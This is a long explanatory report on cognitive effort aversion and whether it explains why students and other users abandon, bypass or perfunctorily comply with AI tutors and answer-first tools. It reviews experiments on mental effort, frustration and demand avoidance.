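# Cognitive effort aversion as an explanation for rejecting AI tools that make users think

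## The explanation and the AI tools it is about

Effort aversion is the tendency to dislike mental effort and avoid it when it brings no gain. Psychologists have long studied it with laboratory tasks, and researchers who design AI tools now use it to explain why people dislike or abandon tools that make them think. These tools, called judgment-preserving in this report, require the user to do part of the thinking before or while receiving help. Direct-answer AI, such as an ordinary chatbot on its default settings, gives its answer at once and requires no such thinking.

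Suppose a student has a problem set due tonight, and the course's AI tutor shows its answer only after the student has typed one. The student opens a second browser tab, pastes the question into an ordinary chatbot and has a solution within seconds. A university instructor describes a similar problem in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026). In fall 2025, the instructor built a tutor for a course of about fifteen students, designed for Socratic dialogue (leading the student by questions). The instructor found that it worked very well for students who were willing to engage. Those who only wanted a solution got nothing from it, since a chatbot without such limits was "two browser tabs away". This is one teacher's impression of a small class, with no count of how many students left or for what reasons. Cognitive effort aversion is a proposed explanation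 for why students leave.

### Kinds of judgment-preserving tool

With an answer-first tool, the user commits to an answer before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built one in *To Trust or to Think*. People looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their choice. Chen and Gero (2026) made a chatbot version called User Echo in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. After sending a prompt, the user has to draft a tentative reply before the model comments on the draft and adds to it.

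Buçinca and colleagues tried a less demanding design, AI on request, in which people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. They also tried delaying the advice for 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image, hoping that people would form their own hypothesis as they waited.

People who have to wait for an AI tool don't necessarily think while they wait. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), one group of essay writers had a chatbot that would produce text for them only once their own draft contained a position and an argument for it. Another group got the same feature after a matched number of minutes, whatever they had written. The timer unlocked the feature for 60 people in the second group before they submitted their essays. When it did, 38 of them had not yet written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written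 nothing. If people dislike a tool that makes them wait, that is therefore poor evidence that they dislike thinking.

Many AI tutors offer questions instead of solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes ChatGPT's study mode, available since July 2025, as step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. CodeAid, a programming assistant that about 700 students used over 12 weeks, explains concepts and marks mistakes in code without revealing the complete solution, according to the overview of such tutors in *Tutor, Not Solver* (2026). The writing tool in *Critical Inker* (2026) mixes designs. It gives no feedback while the user types, and afterwards a chatbot asks questions that lead the user to the logical errors in the draft.

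Finally, some tools require users to give a reason for accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts this requirement as a cognitive forcing function, a design feature that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" provides the interruption.

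### What counts as rejecting a tool

Rejecting a tool can mean rating it badly, not choosing it, bypassing it, or complying with it perfunctorily. It is easy to measure one of these and then write about another.

Ratings of AI tools usually come from people who were not free to stop using them. In the experiment of Buçinca and colleagues, participants said how much they agreed with "I would like to use this system frequently" about designs that the experimenters had assigned to them. A low score expresses an opinion, and someone who holds it may keep using the tool because it works or because a teacher insists. Presumably, a student can also sincerely recommend a Socratic tutor and still switch to a tool that gives direct answers the night before a deadline.

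Researchers can observe people rejecting a tool only if they offer a choice, which Su and colleagues did in a limited way. Of the 98 writers who unlocked direct text generation by their own drafting, only 46 used it, and the rest stayed with an assistant that guided them. This is weak evidence of what the same people would have picked at the start. The interface stayed in guiding mode until the writer switched, and by then the writer had already worked out a position and an argument, which is much of the thinking that direct generation would have saved.

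Bypass means avoiding the thinking requirement by skipping it, switching it off or using another tool. In ChatGPT's study mode it takes one click, since users can turn the mode off at any point in a conversation, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) noted at the launch. Laboratory studies tend to miss bypass because they restrict it. Su and colleagues disabled copying and pasting between their study page and other windows to discourage people from using outside chatbots. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their data cannot show how many people would have left. Asking the tool for the next step is a borderline case, because students stay with the tool but try to get it to do the planning. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) found that such requests were the second most common kind of student turn, at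 4.4% of the total.

Perfunctory compliance means technically meeting the requirement with almost no thought. One of Chen and Gero's designs required prompts of at least 20 words. One participant padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the model's earlier output. Both would have looked engaged in a usage log that counted words. The study had only 24 participants, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

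Overreliance means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. It differs from bypass because even a user who is willing to put in the effort can do it. A person might type a careful, correct first answer, then replace it with the AI's wrong one. Another might resent every prompt for reasons and still catch the AI's error. Avoiding effort may be a motive for both overreliance and bypass, but if a design reduces overreliance among people who have to use it, we do not yet know whether anyone would choose to use it.

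### What mental effort is

Mental effort is the deliberate use of attention, working memory and control on a task, though the field has no agreed definition. Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once, and control is the ability to override a habitual response for the sake of a goal. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, find accounts of effort as a force, as the use of a resource, and as the link between what a person is capable of and how they actually perform. The last of these suits AI tools best. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018), in *The Effort Paradox*, give the example of someone who can do algebra but fails simple problems because they don't put in the effort. A user who could have judged the AI's advice but didn't is in the same position.

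*Dissociations between data-driven and goal-driven effort reports* distinguishes the effort a task requires from the effort a person chooses to invest. A designer can raise the required effort, but the user decides how much to invest, and a user who complies perfunctorily invests far less than the task requires.

Difficulty, unlike effort, is a property of the task. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) point out in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?* that a blurred image is hard to make out, yet looking at it need not be effortful. Errors and time are harder to separate from effort, because demanding tasks usually take longer and go wrong more often, and people might be avoiding either of those. Fleming, Robinson and Roiser (2023) designed a task to separate them in *Measuring cognitive effort without difficulty*. They offered 290 people small payments to sort nine digits into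 odd and even. Sequences that alternated more often between odd and even took more effort, though the digits were the same. People turned down offers more often when the sequences took more effort, even though the effort level had no significant effect on their success, which averaged about 90%. Time didn't explain the refusals either, since the correlation between how long a level took and how often people accepted it was practically zero (r = 0.002). So effort can put people off by itself, at least when a few pence are at stake.

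Rejection of an answer-first tool is harder to attribute to effort aversion. The tool takes longer and makes the user's mistakes visible, so a person who leaves may be in a hurry or may not want to be wrong. Boredom complicates the explanation further. Inzlicht and colleagues note that people sometimes take on a harder task to escape a dull one, and that staying with a dull task can itself be effortful. A student who quits after a tutor's tenth question might be tired of thinking or bored, and the log would look the same in either case.

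Researchers usually measure how demanding a tool feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with separate scales for mental load, physical load, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Processing and analysis of portable EEG data for cognitive load assessment* describes it in detail. The overall score averages these scales, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean high mental load. Chen and Gero found higher overall workload for all six of their designs than for a plain chatbot, but one of the six made people hold down four keys at once to read the response, so some of that design's load was physical.

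### The argument

With these distinctions in place, the explanation can be set out as an argument:

1. People experience thinking as a cost.
2. They act to avoid that cost.
3. They weigh it against what the thinking would gain them.
4. A judgment-preserving tool raises the cost above that of an alternative within reach, without a gain the user can see.

Therefore, users reject such tools.

How many of the premises are needed depends on the kind of rejection. Premise 1 may be enough to explain a bad rating. Explaining why users bypass a tool takes all four, including the premise that an alternative is within reach. If users have no alternative, as in a locked-down classroom, the least effortful option may be perfunctory compliance, and the argument then predicts that they will pad their responses instead of leaving.

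Some people choose to think hard even when an easier option offers the same reward, which is evidence against premise 1. Need for cognition is a questionnaire trait that measures how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, and Inzlicht and colleagues report that people who score high on it pursue mental effort where others avoid it. The premise can therefore describe at most a general tendency. Studies of AI tools have mixed results on whether added effort is even unpleasant. In Chen and Gero's study, frustration rose with all six designs, though least with User Echo, the answer-first one. In Su and colleagues' study, writers who had to draft first reported more effort than those with a standard chatbot (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale) but not significantly more frustration. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) concludes that mental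 load and frustration are not directly linked, since effort can feel like exploration when the AI supports the user's reasoning instead of answering. Frustration is also an imperfect test, because people can avoid effort without reporting that it annoys them.

Premise 2 would be doubtful if people said that thinking was burdensome but this did not affect their choices. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) raises a subtler problem. Across six studies with 663 people, it compared how often a person picks the less demanding of two tasks, how much money a person gives up to avoid a demanding memory task, and how well a person does on reasoning problems, many of which have a tempting wrong answer. These measures were essentially uncorrelated (all correlations were below 0.1). People could still avoid effort on average in all these settings, so the finding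 does not refute the premise. But someone who avoids effort in one setting may not avoid it in another, and results from tasks with digits cannot be assumed to apply to chatbots.

If people skipped the thinking just as readily when a mistake would have serious consequences, that would be evidence against premise 3. Fixed habit would then be the better explanation, which would fit one reading of the view that people are cognitive misers who take shortcuts by default. There are at least some signs that people weigh the effort against what they get for it. One of Chen and Gero's participants objected to having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words" and called it "not a good trade-off". But people can give tidy reasons in an interview for something they did without much reflection.

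Premise 4 matters most and is the easiest to get wrong, because it combines claims about the tool, its surroundings and what the user can see. The available alternative need not be another AI. In Chen and Gero's study, people took longer on average with each of the six designs than when writing without AI, so a user who abandoned those tools and wrote unaided would have saved time and might well have thought more. A tool can also bring a real gain that users cannot see while drafting, as in Su and colleagues' study, where participants later had to find errors in AI-written passages without help. Those who had been made to draft first took 17.4 minutes on average, compared with 22.2 for those who had used a standard chatbot, with no significant difference in overall accuracy.

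The premise fails for users who see a tool's benefit but still stop using it, and for tools that people abandon when nothing easier is available. The whole argument is doubtful wherever people keep thinking although a direct answer is free and easy to get, unless they see enough benefit in the effort. Many students say they do keep thinking. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and engineering fields in which 54% said that they used AI to support their own thinking, while 46% said that they took a shortcut by getting answers from it. Students have some reason to overstate their own reasoning, so the true share of shortcuts may be higher. Even so, an explanation predicting that everyone would reject such tools would be wrong about many students.

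## Why thinking feels costly, and when people seek it out

Experiments on mental effort mostly record which task people choose, but someone can turn down a task without finding it unpleasant. Premise 1 is about experience, so it needs evidence of how people feel when they think hard. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024), a meta-analysis, pools such evidence from 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 tasks and then filled in the NASA-TLX. Participants included people categorizing stimuli on a screen, fighter pilots flying simulated missions, and surgeons operating on real patients.

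### How unpleasant thinking is

David and colleagues used two items from the questionnaire, both rated from 0 to 100. One measured effort ("How hard did you have to work to accomplish your level of performance?") and the other measured frustration ("How insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed were you?"). They averaged the group's ratings for each task, then estimated how steeply frustration rises with effort. The slope was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96), so if people found one task 10 points more effortful than another, they also tended to find it about 8.5 points more frustrating. Average frustration was only 34.6, so most of these tasks were mildly unpleasant at worst.

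David and colleagues expected the slope between effort and frustration to depend on the people and the task. If past rewards teach people to like effort, the slope should be flatter for those with a university education or long work experience. They also expected it to be flatter in tasks that give feedback or let people decide how to proceed. But of the 15 characteristics they tested, including these, only the continent made a significant difference. The slope was flatter in studies from Asia than in those from Europe or North America, though still above 0.5. Teenagers in some Asian countries spend very long hours on schoolwork, and David and colleagues suggest that this may make them less averse to effort. But words like "effort" and "annoyed" may also have different connotations in translation.

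Some of these null results are weak evidence. For example, only 47 tasks gave explicit feedback on performance, and the confidence interval for its effect on the slope ran from −0.65 to 0.44. The data are therefore consistent with feedback removing most of the unpleasantness or making it much worse. This uncertainty is unfortunate for designers of AI tutors, since feedback is one of the easiest things for a tutor to give.

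The slope is also a correlation between group averages. Groups that worked harder were more frustrated, but this doesn't show that any one person feels worse when thinking harder. People who feel bad during a task may infer that it took a lot of effort, or something else may cause both. The slope barely changed when David and colleagues added ten characteristics of the tasks and groups to their model, but those characteristics didn't include how often people failed. Someone who keeps getting a problem wrong will probably report both hard work and discouragement, and might have enjoyed the same work if it had succeeded. In Fleming and colleagues' digit-sorting experiment, effort put people off even though they succeeded about equally often at every level. That is some evidence that failure isn't the whole explanation, but it comes from refused offers, not ratings of how the sorting felt.

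Pay could also explain some of the frustration. Participants usually got the same payment however demanding their task was, so those with harder tasks earned less for their effort and may have resented it. David and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They tried to compare tasks that paid for good performance with tasks that did not, but only 11 tasks offered performance pay.

Evidence from outside the questionnaire also supports the meta-analysis. David and colleagues cite work linking mental effort to tension in a muscle used in frowning, and a study in which people under some conditions chose physical pain over mental effort. How a task feels also seems to affect what people do next. According to the review *Cognitive Control*, people's decisions to repeat a task were better explained by their own ratings of effort, confidence and satisfaction than by the corresponding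 objective measures.

### Theories of the cost

Researchers still disagree about why thinking feels unpleasant. The main theories differ on when a given question from an AI tutor should feel worst, and therefore on what would drive a user away.

Depletion theories hold that self-control and hard thinking draw on a limited resource. Roy Baumeister, the psychologist most associated with the idea, linked this resource to glucose, the sugar that fuels the brain. If he was right, an AI tutor's twentieth question should feel worse than its first, regardless of what else the student could be doing, and rest should help. People do put in less effort as a task goes on, as Inzlicht and colleagues note. But the depletion effect has replicated poorly in other laboratories, and the glucose explanation now looks implausible. Tired people persist longer when offered a reward, which would be strange if the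 resource had run out. Their performance also depends on whether they believe that willpower runs out.

These findings are stronger evidence against the idea that people run out of a mental resource than against the idea that thinking gets harder with time. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes that the brain's units for effortful processing gradually weaken with long use and overload. If so, a reward could still get people to continue, but continuing would take more effort.

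A different theory starts from the limit on how many controlled processes a person can run at once. Most people cannot do long division in their heads while following a conversation, even when well rested. The tutor's question should then feel hardest when it interrupts something the student is trying to keep in mind, such as a half-finished argument. This limit does not by itself explain why thinking would be unpleasant when there is nothing for it to interfere with.

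*Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* (Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht, 2023) summarizes an explanation that Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 for why thinking feels effortful. Cognitive control is limited, so using it on one task means giving up the benefits of using it on another, which economists call an opportunity cost. Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people experience this opportunity cost as the feeling of effort, which keeps them from using control on whatever happens to be in front of them. The same thinking should therefore feel worse when a person has something better to do with their mind.

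This implies that thinking through the same question should feel more effortful when a chatbot is available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished answer is worth 10 to a student and an hour with friends is worth 4. Without a chatbot, a student who spends the hour thinking gets the answer but gives up the 4. With a chatbot, the student could have both the answer and the hour with friends, so spending the hour thinking means giving up 14 for an answer still worth 10. If the student also values learning how to solve the problem at 6, thinking is worth 16 and is still the better choice, but it should feel more effortful than it would have without the chatbot.

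A little evidence suggests that alternatives affect people in this way. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which people with nothing to do disliked being idle more in a room full of things they could have been doing than in a room without them. Inzlicht and colleagues report that people will often give more to charity when a fundraising event is strenuous, but are less likely to take part in such an event when there is an obvious, effortless way to raise money for the same cause. These findings are about idleness and choices, so neither shows that thinking itself feels worse when an alternative is available. A direct test would have people rate the same tutor questions with and without a chatbot at hand.

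Kurzban's opportunity-cost theory has trouble explaining why effort fades when a task becomes absorbing. *When do we experience effort?* gives the example of someone reading a difficult book for a book club. Reading is worth 10 to them and watching television is worth 5. The reading feels effortful at first, but the book turns out to be good, its value rises to 15, and the effort disappears, even though television is still worth 5 and the opportunity cost hasn't changed. Kurzban's defenders could say that people feel the gap between the two activities, which has widened in the book's favour, but reading felt like work even when the book was already the better option. The value of the alternative can therefore be at most part of what makes thinking feel effortful, and a tutor that interests the student might be able to compete with a chatbot that is just as easy to reach as before.

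### Giving up after losing AI help

If an easy alternative makes thinking feel worse, people who have just used AI might be less willing to think without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials relevant to this question, with a total of 1,222 participants.

In the first trial, every participant got 15 fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had loaded each problem and its solution into the assistant, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. They took the assistant away without warning for the last three problems, which were the same for both groups. Participants could skip any problem, and neither a skip nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

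The second trial fixed two weaknesses of the first. In the first trial, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying, so more of them may have remained in the AI group. In the second trial, the researchers used an unaided pretest instead. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to the pretest, so that both groups would lose something before the final problems. In the third trial, they used reading comprehension questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

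| Trial | People analysed | Final problems solved, after AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping (p = 0.24) in the second trial, the largest and best controlled of the fraction trials. So the evidence that people solve fewer problems after losing AI is stronger than the evidence that they give up more often.

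In the second trial, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who said they mainly got answers from it skipped 13% of the final problems. Those who said they asked for hints or clarifications skipped 5%, slightly below the control group's 7%. The groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for hints may be more persistent to begin with.

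The results are evidence against the idea that thinking uses up a mental store, at least over 10 or 15 minutes. The control group had done more unaided thinking before the final problems, so depletion should have made them give up more, but they gave up less in all three trials.

The results do not fit the opportunity-cost theory neatly. The assistant was gone during the final problems, and in the theory's simplest form, an alternative that has disappeared should no longer make thinking feel worse. The theory may still apply because participants knew they could open a chatbot in another browser tab, although the researchers had asked them not to use one. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect the task to take less time, so working unaided feels more effortful by comparison. How effortful thinking feels would then depend on what people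 have become used to as well as on what else they could be doing. But nobody asked the participants how effortful the final problems felt, so the trials do not show that thinking had come to feel more effortful.

People might have skipped more for other reasons. The control group had practised on the earlier fractions, so they may have been better at the later ones. Someone who doesn't know how to start a problem has more reason to skip it than someone who does, so skipping may partly reflect ability, although Liu and colleagues treat it as an independent measure of motivation because wrong answers carried no penalty. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading trial, where five questions are unlikely to have taught anyone much, though few people skipped anything there. Some participants may have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people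 who never struggle with problems don't find out what they are capable of. They might then give up because they underestimate themselves, even if thinking feels no worse to them than before.

### People who choose to think

The strongest objection to premise 1 is that people often think hard when nobody makes them. Millions play chess, and *More Effort, Less Fatigue* points to crosswords and Sudoku, which are demanding and usually bring no outside reward. Inzlicht and colleagues use the term "effort paradox" to describe how people avoid effort but also value it, and sometimes choose an activity because it is hard.

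Much of the evidence that Inzlicht and colleagues cite concerns the products of effort. People will pay more for furniture they assembled themselves than for the same furniture preassembled, and they like a group more if they had to work to get into it. These findings are compatible with Premise 1, and one explanation of them depends on it, since a reward may look better when it follows something unpleasant. The objection depends on evidence that people value the effort itself, and Inzlicht and colleagues say there is less of that.

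According to psychologist Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness, if hard work repeatedly leads to reward, the feeling of working hard should itself become rewarding, or at least less unpleasant. In one of his experiments, which David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run back and forth in an alley five times for a reward, and five others only once. Later, the rats that had worked harder put more effort into an unrelated task, pressing a lever. Experiments with people have had similar results. College students and older children rewarded for completing demanding mental tasks later persisted longer on unrelated tasks than those rewarded for easy ones.

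David and colleagues point out that Eisenberger's studies measured behaviour, not feelings. A student who has just earned rewards for solving hard problems may persist with the next one because they expect another reward, while disliking the effort as much as ever. This may not matter much for an AI tutor as long as the rewards continue. But if the student is working only for the expected reward, their persistence should fade once hard work stops earning one.

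Need for cognition, a trait measured by questionnaire, is the most direct evidence that some people enjoy thinking. People with high scores agree with statements such as "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve." Their scores are stable over time, and they need less incentive to take on mental work. They also seem to do more of it unprompted. In one study, they remembered more of the arguments in a text on a surprise memory test. It is less certain that they enjoy the work while doing it. David and colleagues report that some studies found a correlation between the trait and enjoyment of a mental task people had just done, while others found none. Their own meta-analysis had no scores for the trait, so it used education as a rough stand-in. University-educated groups found effort no less unpleasant than other groups did.

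Wu and colleagues tested the objection in 12 studies with 1,225 people, who repeatedly chose between a mental task and about ten seconds of doing nothing or passively watching. They chose the hardest task, adding 3 to each of four digits shown one after another, over a blank screen 58 to 60% of the time. Adding 1 to each digit was about as popular as doing nothing, or slightly less so. In two studies, people could do a Stroop task, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or watch the computer do it. They chose to do it themselves 63% and 67% of the time.

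Across all the studies, people slightly preferred effort to doing nothing, but this preference disappeared when Wu and colleagues relaxed their rules for excluding participants. One rule had excluded 780 of the 2,311 recruits because they admitted doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones. That made sense for comparing effort with idleness, but it left out people who chose a third option, as anyone with a phone can. Participants also chose effort less often as the trials went on. In a laboratory study with 100 trials, they showed no initial preference between the Stroop task and doing nothing, but they chose the task only 40% of the time overall.

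People may prefer thinking to boredom without preferring it to anything else. In the studies that measured these reactions, participants generally found the mental task at least as frustrating as doing nothing, but more meaningful. Direct-answer AI rarely leaves users idle, since they can get the answer and move on to something they like. Using a tool that delays its advice for 30 seconds, like the one Buçinca and colleagues tried, is closer to doing nothing, and some users might be happier working on a question during the delay.

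People also differ in which task they choose when both take effort, perhaps because some find the hard task easier than others do. In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, most people strongly preferred the easy task, but a subset sometimes chose the hard one, especially for a higher reward. How much the reward affected people's choices depended on how much slower they were at the hard task.

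In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, Randez and Hélie (2024) tried to remove such differences in ability. They adjusted two versions of a task to each student, so that everyone got roughly the same share of answers right on the easy version and a lower share on the hard one. The students then chose between the versions 18 times. Randez and Hélie called students demand-avoidant if they picked the hard version at most four times and challenge-seeking if they picked it at least 14 times. Across three experiments with different tasks, 25 of the 116 students were avoidant, 18 were challenge-seeking and 73 were in between. If everyone had chosen at random, each extreme group would have averaged fewer than one member per experiment.

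Randez and Hélie describe the 73 students in between as indifferent, but the label is too broad. It would include a student who clearly preferred the easy version, choosing it 13 times out of 18. Some students may also not have noticed a difference in effort. In the first experiment, a line-judging task, eight of 38 could not tell which version took more effort. In the third, where students reproduced a pattern from memory, everyone found the hard version more effortful. Of those 40 students, 14 avoided it, nine sought it out, and the group in between shrank to 17. When people can feel the difference, more of them have a preference, and a sizeable minority prefer the hard version.

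The kind of task may matter as much as how hard it is. In *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making*, Randez and Hélie (2025) gave 98 students easy and hard versions of a memory task, a key-pressing task and a mixture of the two. Twenty-one students chose according to how well they had done on each option, some preferring the ones they were good at and others the ones they found hard. Another 29 consistently preferred one type of task to another, whatever their performance, and the rest fitted none of the patterns tested. Students had to carry out only 13% of their choices, so picking a hard task committed them to little extra work. Still, a student who enjoys a Socratic tutor in programming might dislike the same tutor in statistics.

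### Despite the effort or because of it

David and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that people play chess because they value winning, improving and feeling competent more than they dislike the effort. A keen player can find chess fun while still finding the hard thinking unpleasant. Those high in need for cognition may value these rewards more, or get them more often because they are good at thinking. On this view, premise 1 holds even for people who love puzzles, and they differ from others in how much reward they get for the effort.

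In their review *Do people really avoid effort?*, André and four colleagues (2026) argue instead that people avoid wasted effort, and that effort itself is a neutral cost, like money. People don't dislike spending money as such, but they object to paying for something worthless. In Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion*, André bases this partly on child development. Ten-month-old babies try harder at a problem after watching an adult persevere, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. André argues that an inborn dislike of effort should be visible at these ages.

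The children's smiles are weak evidence on this point because they come after success. A child might dislike the struggle and be all the more pleased when it is over. André notes that people prefer the easier option only when the rewards are equal, and that the preference disappears when the harder option is rewarded enough. But people would weigh effort against reward in this way whether effort felt neutral or unpleasant. The proposal is harder to dismiss as an explanation of the meta-analysis. If most participants got a fixed payment however hard they worked, their extra effort was wasted in André's sense, and that could be what annoyed them.

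Premise 1 can still be true if André is right, because effort would still be a cost, even if a neutral one. But a tool's designer should then respond differently, since making the tutor's questions easier would help less than convincing students that answering them is worth their time.

What would tell us whether people ever value the effort itself? Inzlicht and colleagues offer a formula that helps:

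Expected value = (chance of each outcome × value of that outcome, added up) + value of the effort

Effort can make an activity more attractive in two ways under this formula. It might raise the value of the outcome, so that a solved puzzle is worth more because the person worked for it. Or the effort might be rewarding in itself, which offsets its cost whether or not the person succeeds.

People may value effort because it makes success worth more, or because it is rewarding in itself. Suppose working hard on a chess puzzle adds 5 to the value of solving it. The effort then adds 4 to the expected value if the chance of solving it is 80%, but only 0.5 if the chance is 10%, and failing would also hurt more if effort magnifies bad outcomes too. If the effort instead carries its own reward of 4, it adds 4 in both cases. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by making success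 unlikely, or by never telling people whether they succeeded, and seeing who still picks the hard version. The people who did the Stroop task themselves more often than they watched a computer do it had no reward to gain from doing it, which suggests that the activity itself has some value, though they may just have been escaping boredom.

Researchers could test premise 1 more directly by varying effort while keeping success and pay constant, as Fleming and colleagues did, and asking people how they feel during the task. If people with a high need for cognition felt better as the effort rose, the premise would be false for them. If they felt worse but still chose to do more, David and colleagues would be right. But as David and colleagues acknowledge, effort that has become less unpleasant may look just like effort that brings more reward. A sense of mastery is especially hard to hold constant,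 since people get it from doing difficult things.

Even if chess players love the effort, we can infer little from them about students doing homework. Chess programs have long been able to find better moves than any human in seconds, but people still play without them because they want to play the game themselves. For a student who only wants something to hand in, a chatbot's solution is enough. Inzlicht and colleagues observe that exerting effort feels meaningless when an effortless alternative is obvious, as the chatbot is for such a student.

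## Experiments in which people choose the less demanding task

Premise 2 says that people act to avoid mental effort. Psychologists long took this for granted, extending Clark Hull's 1943 "law of less work" from physical to mental effort. Kool, McGuire and colleagues knew of no direct test, so they designed one in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (2010). In their demand selection task, people choose repeatedly between two options that differ in how much mental control they require. Psychologists call a preference for the easier option demand avoidance.

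### The demand selection task

In the first experiment, 43 people saw two face-down decks of cards on a screen. On each of 500 trials they chose a deck, and a card turned over to show a coloured number. If the number was blue, they said whether it was less than five. If it was purple, they said whether it was even.

Answering the same question twice in a row is easier than switching, because a switch means dropping one rule and bringing back the other. In the low-demand deck, the colour changed from the previous trial only 10% of the time, so people who stayed with it could mostly keep answering the same question. In the high-demand deck, the colour changed 90% of the time. Kool and colleagues didn't tell people about this difference, but did tell them that they could move between the decks whenever they liked, and could choose one more often if it began to seem preferable.

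People chose the low-demand deck 68% of the time on average, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time. In a second experiment, which used letters, people had no preference in the first five-minute run but a strong one by the third, as one would expect if they were learning from experience which option was harder. In a fourth experiment, 16 people checked subtraction problems, and 73% of the time they chose the option whose problems needed no carrying.

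Later studies have mostly found preferences of a similar size. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019), in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, gave a shorter version of the number task to 811 people online, who chose the easy option 65% of the time. Strobel, Wieder and colleagues (2020), in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance*, found average rates of 66 and 67% among 217 people in Germany. People also avoid a version of the Stroop task in which the word and the ink colour conflict more often, according to *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*. Patzelt and colleagues mention an exception, a study of people with schizophrenia that did not find the overall preference. Still, premise 2 seems true on average when two dull tasks pay the same.

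### What a 65% preference means

People varied widely around the 65% average, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. If their rates roughly followed a bell curve, about two thirds of them chose the easy option between 47% and 83% of the time. Someone choosing at random on 300 trials would nearly always choose it between 44% and 56% of the time. Many people therefore had a definite preference, and some preferred the harder option. In the study by Strobel and colleagues, one person chose the easy option only 3% of the time and another chose it every time.

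In two of their experiments, Kool and colleagues tested each person's choices separately. Of those 35 people, 14 significantly preferred the easy option and none significantly preferred the hard one. The other 21 may have had no preference, but the test compared only eight runs per person, so it could easily have missed a mild preference.

The average participant, who chose the easier option 65% of the time, also saved only 30% of the effort they could have saved, measured by how often they had to switch questions. The easier option required a switch on 10% of trials and the harder one on 90%, so choosing at random would require a switch on 50%. A 65% preference lowers that to 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 90% = 38%, a reduction of 12 percentage points out of a possible 40.

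People didn't avoid the harder option more often partly because they had to try both to find out which was easier. They may also have wanted some variety, and some may have thought the experimenter expected them to use both. The wording of the instructions seems to matter too. In pilot studies, Strobel and colleagues left out the sentence telling people they could choose one option more often if they preferred it, and the preference for the easy option disappeared. Perhaps people need permission to act on a preference they already have, but the preference can't be very strong if leaving out one sentence removes it.

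### Effort, time or errors

People in these experiments might still have been avoiding mistakes or slowness instead of effort. Mistakes are the less convincing explanation of the two. In the first experiment of Kool and colleagues, 14 people had a higher error rate on the low-demand deck, and they still chose it 80% of the time. In the letter experiment, people were about as likely to repeat their choice after a block with errors (72%) as after one without (73%). In the subtraction experiment, people chose the easy option 62% of the time even before their first error in a run. So people weren't simply reacting to mistakes, though they may still have avoided the option on which they expected to make them.

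Time is harder to rule out as an explanation for these choices. Kool and colleagues told people in the first experiment that they would work for an hour whatever they chose, so that nobody would pick the easy deck to leave early. But people could still have picked it because they disliked slow trials.

Their sixth experiment addressed this with a game that people could win by either filling a grid with coloured pieces or emptying it. One key added pieces and the other removed them, but the keys swapped roles depending on the colour of the pieces, which changed at random. Someone who switched from filling to emptying therefore had to reverse the rule they were using. In many games, the number of pieces suddenly changed sharply, so a person who had been filling the grid might find it nearly empty. Changing goals was then the quickest way to win.

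People kept pursuing the old goal after 43% of the jumps that made it the slower one, but they picked the slower goal at the start of only 34% of comparable games. This modest difference means that people sometimes accepted a longer game to avoid switching rules. When Kool and colleagues paid another group one or ten cents per game, people kept the slower old goal after 32% of jumps and picked the slower goal at the start of 30% of comparable games, a difference that was no longer significant. If people had kept the old goal only because their fingers were used to it, a few cents should not have mattered.

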